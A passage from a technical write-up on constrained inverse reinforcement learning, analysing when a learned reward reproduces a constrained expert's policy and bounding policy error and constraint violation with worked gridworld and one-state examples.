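which means that no reward in the class other than zero is a combination of shaping terms and costs. This has an awkward consequence for the unconstrained learner. Suppose the same class also passed the span test, so that $\Psi\xi^*=\Phi w+D\eta$ for some $w$ and $\eta$. Then $\Phi w=\Psi\xi^*-D\eta$ would be a combination of costs and shaping terms, and by the rank condition it would be zero. The priced cost would be pure shaping, and the constraint would have no effect on the expert. So whenever the constraint does change the expert's behaviour, a class that meets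 the rank condition fails the span test. Features that let a constrained learner identify the reward in this way leave an unconstrained learner unable to reproduce the behaviour.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) compared two reward classes in a gridworld of 36 cells. The expert receives a reward of 0.5 in each of two cells, and two rectangles of cells each carry a cost with a limit of 0.02. The first class has one feature for each of the 20 boundary cells and satisfies the rank condition. The second has a feature for every cell, so it contains both costs and passes the span test. Both learners were given the expert's exact occupancy measure. Their error is the summed absolute difference between that measure and the one obtained by optimising the learned reward under the original limits. The unconstrained learner's error was 0.095 with the boundary features and 0.0093 with all 36, while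 the constrained learner's was below 0.00001 in both cases. In theory the unconstrained learner could have reached zero with all 36 features, so the 0.0093 probably comes from the iterative solver.

The same experiment illustrates how bounding the reward class can exclude the corrected reward. In another run, the absolute values of the weights could sum to at most 1. The expert's own reward already reaches that limit, and the corrected reward needs additional weight on the costly cells. The unconstrained learner's policy error was quite large, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute to non-realizability.

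Later work has focused on using demonstrations from several environments to recover rewards that remain valid under other transition laws. Villin and colleagues choose those environments actively, in a setting without constraints. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that conditions which guarantee transfer when the experts' policies are known exactly no longer guarantee it when the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations. A learner that ignored a constraint recovers a reward with the limit built in, even from perfect data. If the cap in the one-state example is lifted, the expert moves to 0.88 but the learner stays at 0.75.

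## Experts that must randomise and experts that never take an action

The span test relies on entropy regularisation to make the optimal policy unique. It also requires the expert to give every action some probability, since otherwise $\log\pi_E$ is not finite. If the expert and learner optimise without an entropy bonus, a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal can make other policies optimal too, so the learner may follow one of those instead. If they use the bonus but a hard constraint forbids the expert from taking an action, no reward can make the learner never take it, although a large penalty makes it rare.

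### The expert is one optimum among many

Take one state and two actions again, now without regularisation. The expert's reward is $[0,1]$ and the second action is capped at three quarters, so the expert's policy is $[0.25,0.75]$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this example to show why their equivalence needs strict convexity. At price $\xi$, a policy that chooses the second action with probability $p$ has the Lagrangian

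$$L(p,\xi)=p+\xi\big(\tfrac34-p\big)=(1-\xi)\,p+\tfrac34\xi.$$

The maximum is at $p=1$ when $\xi<1$ and at $p=0$ when $\xi>1$, so the dual function is $1-\xi/4$ up to $\xi=1$ and $3\xi/4$ beyond. Its minimum, at $\xi^*=1$, is $3/4$, which equals the expert's return. (The paper prints $1/2$ here, but its own formula gives $3/4$.) The corrected reward is $[0,1]-[0,1]=[0,0]$. Every policy is optimal for this reward, including the expert and a policy that always takes the capped action.

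In general, dropping strict convexity weakens the earlier equality between the two sets of optima to containment:

$$\arg\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{F}}\langle r,\mu\rangle\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\langle r-\Psi\xi^*,\mu\rangle.$$

Without regularisation, no reward can make a randomising expert the only optimal policy. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that knows a reward and infers a correction to add to it. The paper shows that, without regularisation, the expert is optimal for the sum exactly when every action the expert takes satisfies $Q(s,a)=V(s)$ and every action it never takes satisfies $Q(s,a)\le V(s)$. Here $V(s)$ is the expert's expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its expected return if it takes $a$ first. So if an optimal expert sometimes takes each of two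 actions in a state, both have the same $Q$ value, and a policy that always takes one of them is also optimal.

The number of constraints limits how much an expert has to randomise. The expert solves a linear program with $n$ flow equations and $k$ cost limits, and a corner solution has at most $n+k$ positive entries. If the expert visits all $n$ states, each state needs at least one positive entry, which leaves at most $k$ for randomising. With a single constraint, an expert at a corner therefore randomises in at most one state, between two actions. This expert typically sits on an edge of $\mathcal{M}$ that joins two deterministic policies, one within the limit and one beyond it, and the corrected reward makes the whole edge optimal. Picking the wrong one of these policies hardly matters if the state where they differ is rarely visited, but it can matter a great deal if every journey passes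 through that state.

An entropy bonus with a small weight $\beta$ breaks the tie, but only weakly. The corrected reward in the example becomes $[0,\beta\log3]$, and an error of $\delta$ in the second entry shifts the log-odds of the second action by $\delta/\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$ the correct entry is 0.011. If the learner overestimates it by 0.02, it takes the capped action 96 percent of the time, and if it underestimates it by 0.02, it does so 29 percent of the time. A reward can therefore reproduce the behaviour in theory, but it has to be accurate to within a small fraction of $\beta$.

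### Problems with no safe deterministic policy

In the capped example, an unregularised learner might happen to settle on the first action, which is safe. Lindner and colleagues construct a problem in which the learner cannot be safe by luck in this way. Their Proposition 1 states that for some constrained MDPs, given any optimal expert policy and any reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return, the resulting unconstrained problem has unsafe optimal policies.

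The proof uses one state, two actions and a discount factor of zero. One cost is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the other cost is the reverse, and both limits are $1/2$. A permitted policy can take neither action more than half the time, so the only permitted policy takes each with probability $1/2$. Suppose this policy is optimal for some reward $[x,y]$. A policy that takes the second action with probability $p$ has return $(1-p)x+py$, which is linear in $p$ and so can have a maximum at $p=1/2$ only if it is constant. Then $x=y$ and every policy is optimal, including the two deterministic ones, which each exceed a limit by a factor of two.

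By the proposition, some optimal policies are unsafe, though the learner won't necessarily choose one. But many standard solvers, such as value iteration, return a deterministic policy, which always violates the constraint here.

The argument depends on the objective being linear. An entropy bonus makes it nonlinear, and under a constant reward the fair coin is then the unique optimum. Lindner and colleagues count maximum-entropy methods among the standard approaches to inverse reinforcement learning, but their counterexample applies only if the learner drops the bonus and acts greedily on the learned reward. The proposition is therefore best read as a warning about optimising a learned reward without regularisation, rather than as a general objection to reward learning, although Lindner and colleagues take it as a reason to learn the constraints instead.

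This situation can also arise without contrived costs. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to monitor two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, from a base $R_0$. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should spend as much of the rest as possible at the base. It achieves this by choosing each available move with probability one half, so that it spends a third of its time in each place.

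Suppose the reward is 1 for being at the base, plus the two requirements weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If $\lambda_1$ exceeds both 1 and $\lambda_2$, the best policy stays in $R_1$ forever, and likewise for $\lambda_2$ and $R_2$. The right behaviour is optimal only at $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, where every place is worth the same and all policies are optimal, so no weighting singles it out.

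### What a zero duality gap establishes

All this may seem to contradict strong duality, which the corrected reward relies on. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that strong duality holds even without regularisation, if the rewards are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies the constraints.

Their proof shows that the best achievable return is a concave function of the limits. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the best policies under two settings of the limits, the policy whose occupancy lies halfway between theirs has the average of their returns and of their costs. It therefore respects the averaged limits, so the best return under those limits is at least the average of the two best returns. The same argument works for any other weights, which proves concavity. A standard result of convex analysis then implies that the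 duality gap is zero.

The proof compares optimal values without identifying the policies that attain the dual value. In the capped example, the optimal multiplier is $\xi^*=1$. The policy that always takes the second action earns 1 but exceeds the cap by $1/4$, so its Lagrangian is $1 - 1/4 = 3/4$. The policy that never takes it earns 0 but stays $3/4$ below the cap, so its Lagrangian is $0 + 3/4 = 3/4$. The expert earns $3/4$ and exactly meets the cap, so its Lagrangian is also $3/4$. Among the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, the ones that solve the constrained problem are those that respect every limit and exactly meet each limit with a positive multiplier. The learner cannot identify these policies without the costs and the limits, which it does not have.

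Yue and colleagues cite the theorem and conclude that one can obtain the constrained optimal policy from the unconstrained objective. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, that follows if the maximiser is unique. Without regularisation, the maximiser is never unique for an expert that has to randomise.

Even the equality of values requires a known transition law. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap in which the agent knows only that a transition probability lies in some interval. The gap disappears when the interval shrinks to a point. The argument for containment also no longer applies to an expert who plans against the worst case in such an interval.

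### Letting the multiplier move

If no fixed price works, one can change the price while the agent acts. This is what Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose. They treat the multiplier as part of the state and train a policy $\pi(a\mid s,\lambda)$ that is optimal for the priced reward at every value of $\lambda$. During execution the agent follows this policy for a short epoch, measures the average cost $\bar c_k$, and updates the price. Written for a cost with limit $b$, the update is

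$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\eta\,(\bar c_k-b)\big]_+,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and the bracket replaces negative values by zero.

In the capped example, suppose $\eta=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.98$. The second action is worth $1-0.98$, which is positive, so the agent takes it. Its cost is 1, which is 0.25 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.05 to 1.03. The second action's value is now negative, so the agent takes the first, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.15 to 0.88. Three epochs of the second action bring $\lambda$ back to 1.03. The agent therefore takes the second action in three epochs out of four, which matches the expert's frequency, but it does not follow the expert's policy in any epoch.

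Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this works in general for long-run averages. The trajectory satisfies the constraints with probability one, and the expected reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds the distance between a single step's cost and its limit. They assume that some policy satisfies every constraint strictly. The fair-coin problem has no such policy, so the theorem does not cover it, although the update happens to alternate between the two actions there if both earn the same reward. The agent cannot stop updating and keep the last policy, because each policy along the way may be a bad one. Early violations also become negligible only in the long run. Starting from $\lambda=0$, the agent in the example takes the capped action for about twenty epochs in a row, and discounting gives those epochs the most weight.

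In the monitoring problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2021) ran 1,000 epochs of ten steps. The agent's probability of staying in $R_1$ jumped between 0 and 1, while the share of time it spent there settled at one third. They also tried a conventional method that adjusts the policy and the multiplier together by small gradient steps. The policy switched in the same way, but it lagged about 8,000 epochs behind the multiplier, and the temporary violations were larger. In a continuous version with four regions, all 100 runs met the required time shares of 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent.

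One can also average the policies produced by successive updates. In the one-state example, this gives $[0.25,0.75]$ directly. Averaging is awkward for neural networks because averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour, so one would have to store the whole sequence of policies.

In an inverse problem, the remedy requires the agent to measure the cost as it goes and to know the limit, so the agent no longer relies on a reward alone. It recovers the expert's average behaviour but not the expert's action probabilities.

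Later work still adds constraint information to the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) tracks the accumulated constraint signal and uses a reshaped reward that stays bounded, as its regret analysis requires. It contrasts this with a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues, which sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has violated the constraint, to rule out violations with probability one. No finite penalty would achieve this under entropy regularisation.

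### No finite penalty gives probability zero

Suppose one of two actions is forbidden, and that it is worth $\Delta$ more than the other. The learner subtracts a penalty $\rho$ from its reward. In a single state the softmax policy then takes the forbidden action with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\rho-\Delta)/\beta}},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad\rho=\Delta+\beta\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

This is positive for every finite $\rho$ because the slope of the entropy bonus, $\beta\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero. Raising $p$ slightly above zero therefore always adds more bonus than penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that the gradient $\beta\log\pi$ diverges as the probability of any action goes to zero, so no reward makes a policy optimal if it gives some action zero probability.

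With $\Delta=2$ and $\beta=1$, reducing the forbidden action to one step in a thousand takes a penalty of $2+\log999\approx8.9$. If the reward class caps penalties at 5, the probability is $1/(1+e^3)\approx4.7$ percent per step, and the chance of at least one violation over 100 independent steps is $1-0.953^{100}$, or about 99 percent. Even a penalty of 8.9 leaves a 9.5 percent chance over 100 steps, and getting that below 1 percent takes a penalty of 11.2. Each further tenfold reduction in the per-step probability adds about $2.3\beta$ to the penalty. How close a reward class can get to the expert therefore depends on how large a penalty it allows.

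The hard constraint fails because no multiplier is optimal, although each multiplier has a single optimal policy. The capped example had the opposite problem, an optimal multiplier with many optimal policies. With reward $[0,2]$ and a limit of zero on the second action, the dual function is $\log(1+e^{2-\xi})$, which approaches the expert's objective of zero only as $\xi$ goes to infinity. If the limit were 0.001, the constraint would be soft, the multiplier would be 8.9, and the learner could reproduce the expert exactly.

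Suppose a learner with unbounded weights has reward $[0,w]$ and the expert never takes the second action. The expert's suboptimality gap is $\log(1+e^w)$, and its slope is the learner's probability $p$ of taking that action. Gradient descent with step size 1 therefore lowers $w$ by $p$ at each step, so progress slows as $p$ shrinks. After $t$ steps $w$ is roughly $-\log t$, and after a thousand steps $p$ is still about 0.001. A weight that keeps drifting while the gap slowly approaches zero suggests a hard constraint or an action too rare to appear in the data.

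Demonstrations alone can't distinguish the two cases. If the expert never takes an action in 1,000 independent visits, the 95 percent upper bound on the action's probability is about 0.003. With the numbers above, that rules out penalties below about 7.8, but every larger penalty remains compatible with the data.

A constrained learner can avoid this problem by deleting the costly actions, along with any action that might lead to a state where a cost is unavoidable, and applying entropy regularisation to what remains. The expert gives all remaining actions positive probability, so the earlier theory applies to the smaller problem. A penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$ has the same effect if $\pi_0$ already excludes the forbidden actions, because the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{q^*(s,a)/\beta}$. But this requires someone to put the constraint into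 $\pi_0$ by hand.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Without the entropy bonus, a reward can easily reproduce an expert under hard constraints. Deleting the forbidden actions leaves an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy, so the expert has no reason to randomise. By the condition of Yue and colleagues, an action the expert never takes only needs to satisfy $Q(s,a)\le V(s)$. In the example with $\Delta=2$, any penalty above 2 makes the permitted action strictly better, so the learner takes the forbidden one with probability exactly zero.

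The same holds with many states. Without regularisation the problem is a linear program, and a linear program with an optimal solution has finite multipliers even if no policy stays strictly below the limits. Let $\xi^*$ be such a multiplier for a cost $c\ge0$ with limit zero, and charge a higher price $\xi$. Then

$$\langle r-\xi c,\mu\rangle=\langle r-\xi^*c,\mu\rangle-(\xi-\xi^*)\langle c,\mu\rangle.$$

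The expert maximises the first term and has zero cost, so it is still optimal. Any policy with a positive cost is now suboptimal, so every remaining optimum is safe. If the expert's policy is the only constrained optimum, the learner reproduces it exactly.

The penalty needed to rule out an action can be large. If taking a forbidden action once earns an extra reward of 1 in every later step, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted gain is $0.99/(1-0.99)=99$, and a penalty applied once has to exceed that.

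With a small $\beta$, such as $\beta=0.1$, the capped penalty of 5 is enough to keep the probability of the forbidden action below one in a trillion. But a small $\beta$ also makes the randomising expert very sensitive to errors in the reward, so the choice of $\beta$ depends on which of the two behaviours the learner has to reproduce accurately.

A squared penalty, like the one in the earlier example of a policy with an exact zero, avoids this trade-off. Suppose expert and learner subtract $\tfrac12\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)^2$ at each step instead of adding entropy. The optimal policy is still unique, but the slope of the penalty stays finite at zero. In the example, the derivative of the objective at $p=0$ is $(2-\rho)+1$, so a penalty of 3 suffices for a probability of exactly zero. Under this regularisation any policy at all is uniquely optimal for some reward, namely

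$$r(s,a)=\pi_E(a\mid s)-\tfrac12\sum_{a'}\pi_E(a'\mid s)^2.$$

To check this, we can subtract the penalty from the expected reward in state $s$. The result is $-\tfrac12\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)\big)^2$, which is zero if the learner acts as the expert does and negative otherwise. The formula covers the unregularised expert with one soft constraint, who randomises in one state and never takes most actions elsewhere. For an unregularised learner, no reward makes that expert's randomised policy the only optimal one, and an entropy-regularised learner can't give zero probability to the actions the expert never takes. However, the reward in the formula is little more than a copy of the expert's policy, and a restricted reward class still has to contain it or an equivalent reward.

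The table assumes that the learner has only a reward and optimises it with the regularisation shown.

| Constraint | Regularisation | Exactly reproducible? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, expert has to randomise | None | No | The actions the expert mixes must tie, so other policies are optimal too |
| Soft, expert gives every action positive probability | Entropy | Yes, if the class contains the corrected reward or an equivalent | Each reward has one optimal policy |
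| Hard, deterministic expert | None | Yes, if the class allows a large enough penalty | A finite penalty makes the forbidden action strictly worse |
| Hard | Entropy | No, but the error shrinks exponentially with the penalty | Every finite reward leaves every action some probability |
| Soft or hard | Squared action probabilities | Yes, if the class contains a suitable reward | The optimum is unique and can contain exact zeros |

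## How large the policy error is when no available reward fits

When the reward class contains a reward that explains the expert, the policy error comes only from limited demonstrations and goes to zero as they accumulate. When no reward in the class does, part of the error remains however much data the learner gets. Under entropy regularisation, the approximation error controls this part. It is the smallest suboptimality the expert has under any reward in the class. It limits how far the learner's policy can be from the expert's and, combined with the discount factor, how far the learner can exceed a cost limit. The calculations below assume that the learner can execute the optimal policy for whatever reward it learns.

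### Two states and one feature

Suppose there are two states with two actions each, $\beta=1$, and the states are equally frequent at every step whatever the agent does. The expert's reward is 2 for action 2 and 0 for action 1. A constraint allows action 2 at most half the time in state 1 but doesn't restrict state 2. If action 2 has a cost of 1 in state 1 and all other costs are 0, the limit on the average cost is $1/4$.

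The expert takes action 2 with probability $e^2/(1+e^2)\approx0.88$ in state 2 and 0.50 in state 1. The Lagrange multiplier is 2, because the corrected reward in state 1 has to make both actions equally attractive.

The learner has one feature, which equals 1 for action 2 in either state. Its class contains the expert's reward but not the corrected reward, which differs between the states, so it fails the span test. As in the earlier example with two roads, the unconstrained learner matches the expert's average frequency of action 2:

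$$\hat p=\tfrac12(0.500+0.881)\approx0.690.$$

It takes action 2 with this probability in both states, which exceeds the cap by 38 percent in state 1 and is too low in state 2. In each state, the probabilities of both actions are off by 0.19, so the policy error is 0.38.

A constrained learner with the same feature recovers the expert's policy exactly. Only a weight of 2 matches the expert's probability in state 2, where the constraint has no effect, and with that weight the cap limits the learner to 0.50 in state 1.

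One could also keep the reward the unconstrained learner found and impose the cap afterwards. This removes the violation and halves the policy error, but the learner is still too cautious in state 2 because the learned weight is 0.80 instead of 2.

| | Action 2 in state 1 | Action 2 in state 2 | Policy error | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | None |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 38% |
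| Its reward, with the cap imposed afterwards | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 | None |
| Constrained learner | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | None |

The unconstrained learner's policy error grows as the cap tightens. With a cap of $k$, the error is $0.88-k$, the amount by which the constraint restricts the expert. At a cap of 0.1, the error is 0.78, and the learner takes action 2 in state 1 almost five times as often as the cap allows.

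### How much data a sufficient class needs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error from limited data in their Theorem 5.1. The reward class consists of weighted sums of $d$ features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Let $R$ be the largest absolute value that any feature takes. The learner knows the constraint, and some reward in the class makes the expert optimal among the policies that satisfy it. Suppose the learner sees

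$$N=\left\lceil\frac{32R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2d}{\delta}\right\rceil\text{ trajectories of length } T=\left\lceil\frac{\log(\varepsilon/8R)}{\log\gamma}\right\rceil.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its policy scores at most $\varepsilon$ below the expert's on the expert's own objective, entropy bonus included, and

$$\text{policy error}\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\beta}.$$

The proof compares the expert's true feature averages with the averages in the data. Cutting the trajectories off after $T$ steps changes each average by at most $\gamma^TR\le\varepsilon/8$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample mean strays from its expectation, keeps the sampling error below $\varepsilon/4$ for all $d$ features at once. Because the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the estimated gap is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true gap for every reward in the class. Choosing the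 reward by the estimated gap therefore gives a true gap within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class.

With $R=1$, $d=10$, $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the theorem asks for

$$N=\lceil3200\times\log400\rceil=19{,}173,\qquad T=\lceil\log0.0125/\log0.9\rceil=42.$$

For $\beta=1$, the bound on the policy error is then $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$. This is informative, since the policy error cannot exceed 2, but it is a weak guarantee for so much data. Halving the bound requires dividing $\varepsilon$ by four, which takes sixteen times as many trajectories. A bound of 0.1 requires about 7.7 million trajectories.

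Newer analysis suggests a faster rate than Theorem 5.1 gives. Villin and colleagues prove that, after a warm-up period, the suboptimality of their unconstrained learner falls as $1/N$ up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ in the theorem. With the same conversion from suboptimality to policy error, the policy error would fall as $1/\sqrt N$ instead of $N^{-1/4}$. Both results assume that the class contains the right reward.

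### The suboptimality gap measures the distance between policies

The square root in the theorem comes from an identity that also holds when no reward in the class fits. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise.

Take any reward $r$, and let $\pi_r$ be its optimal policy among all policies and $v$ its optimal value function, bonus included. The formula used for the span test gives

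$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi_r(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Now average both sides over the expert's occupancy measure. By the flow equations, the terms with $v$ add up to $(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)v(s)$, which is the best score $J^*(r)$ that any policy can reach under $r$. Therefore

$$\langle r,\mu_E\rangle=\beta\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\log\pi_r(a\mid s)+J^*(r).$$

The expert's own score is $\langle r,\mu_E\rangle$ plus its entropy bonus, $-\beta\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. Subtracting that score from $J^*(r)$ leaves

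$$\underbrace{J^*(r)-\big(\langle r,\mu_E\rangle+\text{expert's bonus}\big)}_{\text{gap of the expert under }r}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

The expert's suboptimality under $r$ is $\beta$ times the average divergence from the expert's policy to the policy that $r$ induces. The expert's entropy does not depend on $r$, so an unconstrained learner that minimises this suboptimality also maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions under the induced policy.

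Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state this identity as a lemma that also covers constrained problems, but they omit a term for that case. If the learner optimises only over permitted policies and its multipliers under $r$ are $\xi_i$, the gap also includes $\sum_i\xi_i(b_i-\langle c_i,\mu_E\rangle)$. This term is never negative, so the gap is still at least $\beta$ times the divergence, which is enough for the theorem. They also write Pinsker's inequality in the wrong direction, but use it correctly in the proof.

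#### From approximation error to policy error

Write $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ for the approximation error, which is the minimum of the gap over the reward class. Pinsker's inequality says that

$$\Big(\sum_a|p(a)-q(a)|\Big)^2\le2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q).$$

Averaging over the expert's states, and using the fact that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, we get for the best reward in the class

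$$\text{policy error}\le\sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{app}}/\beta}.$$

This is an upper bound, but when $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is positive, the error cannot be zero, because a positive average divergence means that the two policies differ in some state the expert visits.

In the two-state example, the divergence from the expert to the unconstrained learner is 0.078 in state 1 and 0.101 in state 2. The average is 0.090, so the policy error is at most $\sqrt{2\times0.090}\approx0.42$. The actual error is 0.38.

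With limited data, the two sources of error add up under the square root. The sampling argument behind Theorem 5.1 does not require the class to contain the right reward. Write $G$ for the true gap, $\hat G$ for the gap estimated from data, $\hat r$ for the reward that minimises $\hat G$, and $r^*$ for the one that minimises $G$. Then

$$G(\hat r)\le\hat G(\hat r)+\tfrac\varepsilon2\le\hat G(r^*)+\tfrac\varepsilon2\le G(r^*)+\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{app}}+\varepsilon,$$

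and so, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{policy error}\le\sqrt{2(\varepsilon_{\text{app}}+\varepsilon)/\beta}.$$

To apply this to the two-state example, we must rescale the feature to 2 so that the expert's weight is 1. With $R=2$, $d=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula requires 47,218 trajectories and bounds the policy error by 0.62. Using ten thousand times as many trajectories reduces $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 but lowers the bound only to 0.43, nearly all of which comes from the missing feature.

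A small $\beta$ worsens the part of the policy error due to sampling, since the same $\varepsilon$ then allows a larger policy error. It need not affect the part due to approximation. The optimal policy depends only on $r/\beta$, so if the reward class contains every multiple of its rewards, it produces the same policies at any $\beta$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}/\beta$ stays the same for a given expert policy.

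#### Measuring the approximation error

For a linear class without a limit on the weights, there is a simpler formula for $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$. At the minimum of the gap, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, which means that the learner's average of every feature equals the expert's. The learner and the expert therefore earn the same expected reward under every reward in the class, including the learned one. Their scores can differ only in the entropy bonus:

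$$\varepsilon_{\text{app}}=\beta\,\big(\bar H(\hat\pi)-\bar H(\pi_E)\big),$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy over the states that each policy visits. In the two-state example the learner's entropy is 0.619 and the expert's is 0.529, which gives 0.090 again. The learner is more random than the expert because it has blurred two different behaviours into one.

One can estimate both entropies without knowing the cost or the limit, but estimating the expert's entropy from action counts gives a value that is too low. By a standard approximation, the shortfall is about $n(m-1)/(2N)$ for $n$ states, $m$ actions and $N$ independent visits in total. With 36 states, four actions and 10,000 visits, this is 0.0054, which, by Pinsker's inequality, corresponds to an apparent policy error of up to 0.10. Smaller errors are hard to tell from noise without correcting for the bias.

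### How far the learner can exceed the limit

Theorem 5.1 contains no bound on constraint violation because its learner already satisfies the constraint. For an unconstrained learner, we can derive one from the policy error, which we call $e$. The expert satisfies $\langle c,\mu_E\rangle\le b$, so the learner's cost exceeds $b$ by at most $\langle c,\hat\mu-\mu_E\rangle$. We therefore need to bound the difference between the two occupancy measures.

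Let $P_\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a)$. Subtracting the expert's flow equation from the learner's gives

$$\hat\mu(s')-\mu_E(s')=\gamma\sum_s\big(\hat\mu(s)-\mu_E(s)\big)P_{\hat\pi}(s'\mid s)+\gamma\sum_s\mu_E(s)\big(P_{\hat\pi}(s'\mid s)-P_{\pi_E}(s'\mid s)\big).$$

Let $D$ be the sum of the absolute differences on the left. The first sum on the right contributes at most $\gamma D$ and the other at most $\gamma e$, so

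$$D\le\gamma D+\gamma e,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D\le\frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The learner also chooses different actions within each state, which adds at most $e$. The summed difference between the two occupancy measures is therefore at most $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)+e=e/(1-\gamma)$. If the cost lies between 0 and $C$, only half of this difference can count against the learner, because both measures add up to one and any excess in one place is a shortfall elsewhere. The result is

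$$\langle c,\hat\mu\rangle-b\;\le\;\frac{C\,e}{2(1-\gamma)}\;\le\;\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}+\varepsilon}{2\beta}}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters through the term $\gamma D$. A wrong action can take the learner to a state that the expert rarely visits, and the policy error says little about what the learner does there. Suppose the expert always stays in its lane, while the learner leaves it in one step out of a thousand. Once outside, the learner cannot return, and every step there costs 1. The policy error is only 0.002. But with $\gamma=0.99$, the learner's average cost is

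$$\frac{\gamma\times0.001}{1-\gamma+\gamma\times0.001}\approx0.090,$$

and the bound gives 0.10, so the factor isn't merely an artefact of the proof. Papers that define the cost as a plain discounted sum, without the normalising factor $1-\gamma$, have $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the same place.

In the two-state example, actions do not affect transitions, so $D=0$ and the factor disappears. The bound is then $0.38/2=0.19$, while the learner exceeds the limit by $0.345-0.25=0.095$. The bound is twice as large because it allows for costs in both states. The general formula, which does not assume $D=0$, gives 1.9 at $\gamma=0.9$, which is useless because the cost can't exceed 1.

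The bound is on the absolute excess, so it is useful only if it is small compared with the limit. Suppose state 1 occurs only 5 percent of the time. The unconstrained learner then takes action 2 with probability 0.86 in both states, and its policy error is 0.07. In state 1, however, it exceeds the cap by 72 percent, and the average cost is 0.043 instead of 0.025. When the constraint concerns rare situations, a policy with a small error can therefore still exceed the limit by a large percentage.

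#### A violation the learner cannot avoid

If a linear reward class contains the expert's own reward $r_E$ but no reward that explains the expert, the unconstrained learner always breaks a constraint. We can show this when the data are exact, the weights are unlimited and a single constraint is active, with multiplier $\xi^*$.

The learner matches the expert's feature averages, so it earns the same expected reward under $r_E$. It also has more entropy. Its score on the expert's own objective is therefore higher than the expert's by exactly $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$. Under the corrected reward $r_E-\xi^*c$, by contrast, the expert is optimal among all policies. By the KL identity, with the learner now in the place of the suboptimal policy, the learner scores lower than the expert by $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat\mu}[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_E)]$. The two objectives differ only in the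 priced cost, so that cost has to account for the difference:

$$\xi^*\big(\langle c,\hat\mu\rangle-b\big)=\varepsilon_{\text{app}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat\mu}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_E)\big].$$

The excess cost is thus at least $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}/\xi^*$. In the two-state example, this bound is $0.090/2=0.045$. Including the divergence of 0.101 gives the actual excess, $(0.090+0.101)/2\approx0.095$. With several active constraints, the left-hand side becomes a sum over the constraints, so the learner exceeds at least one limit.

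Adding task features will not prevent this if the class still fails the span test. A class that also lacks the expert's reward can err in either direction. For example, a learner that can only represent constant rewards takes action 2 half the time in both states, which is safe here but much too cautious in state 2.

### The 2023 gridworld experiment

In the 36-cell gridworld described earlier, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also tested the learned rewards with the cost limits removed. The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a random neighbouring cell. The entropy weight is 1.

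Both reward classes contain the expert's reward, but only the one with a feature for every cell can also express penalties for the two costly rectangles. Each learner alternates between small gradient steps on its reward weights and on its policy, and the constrained learner also adjusts a multiplier for each rectangle.

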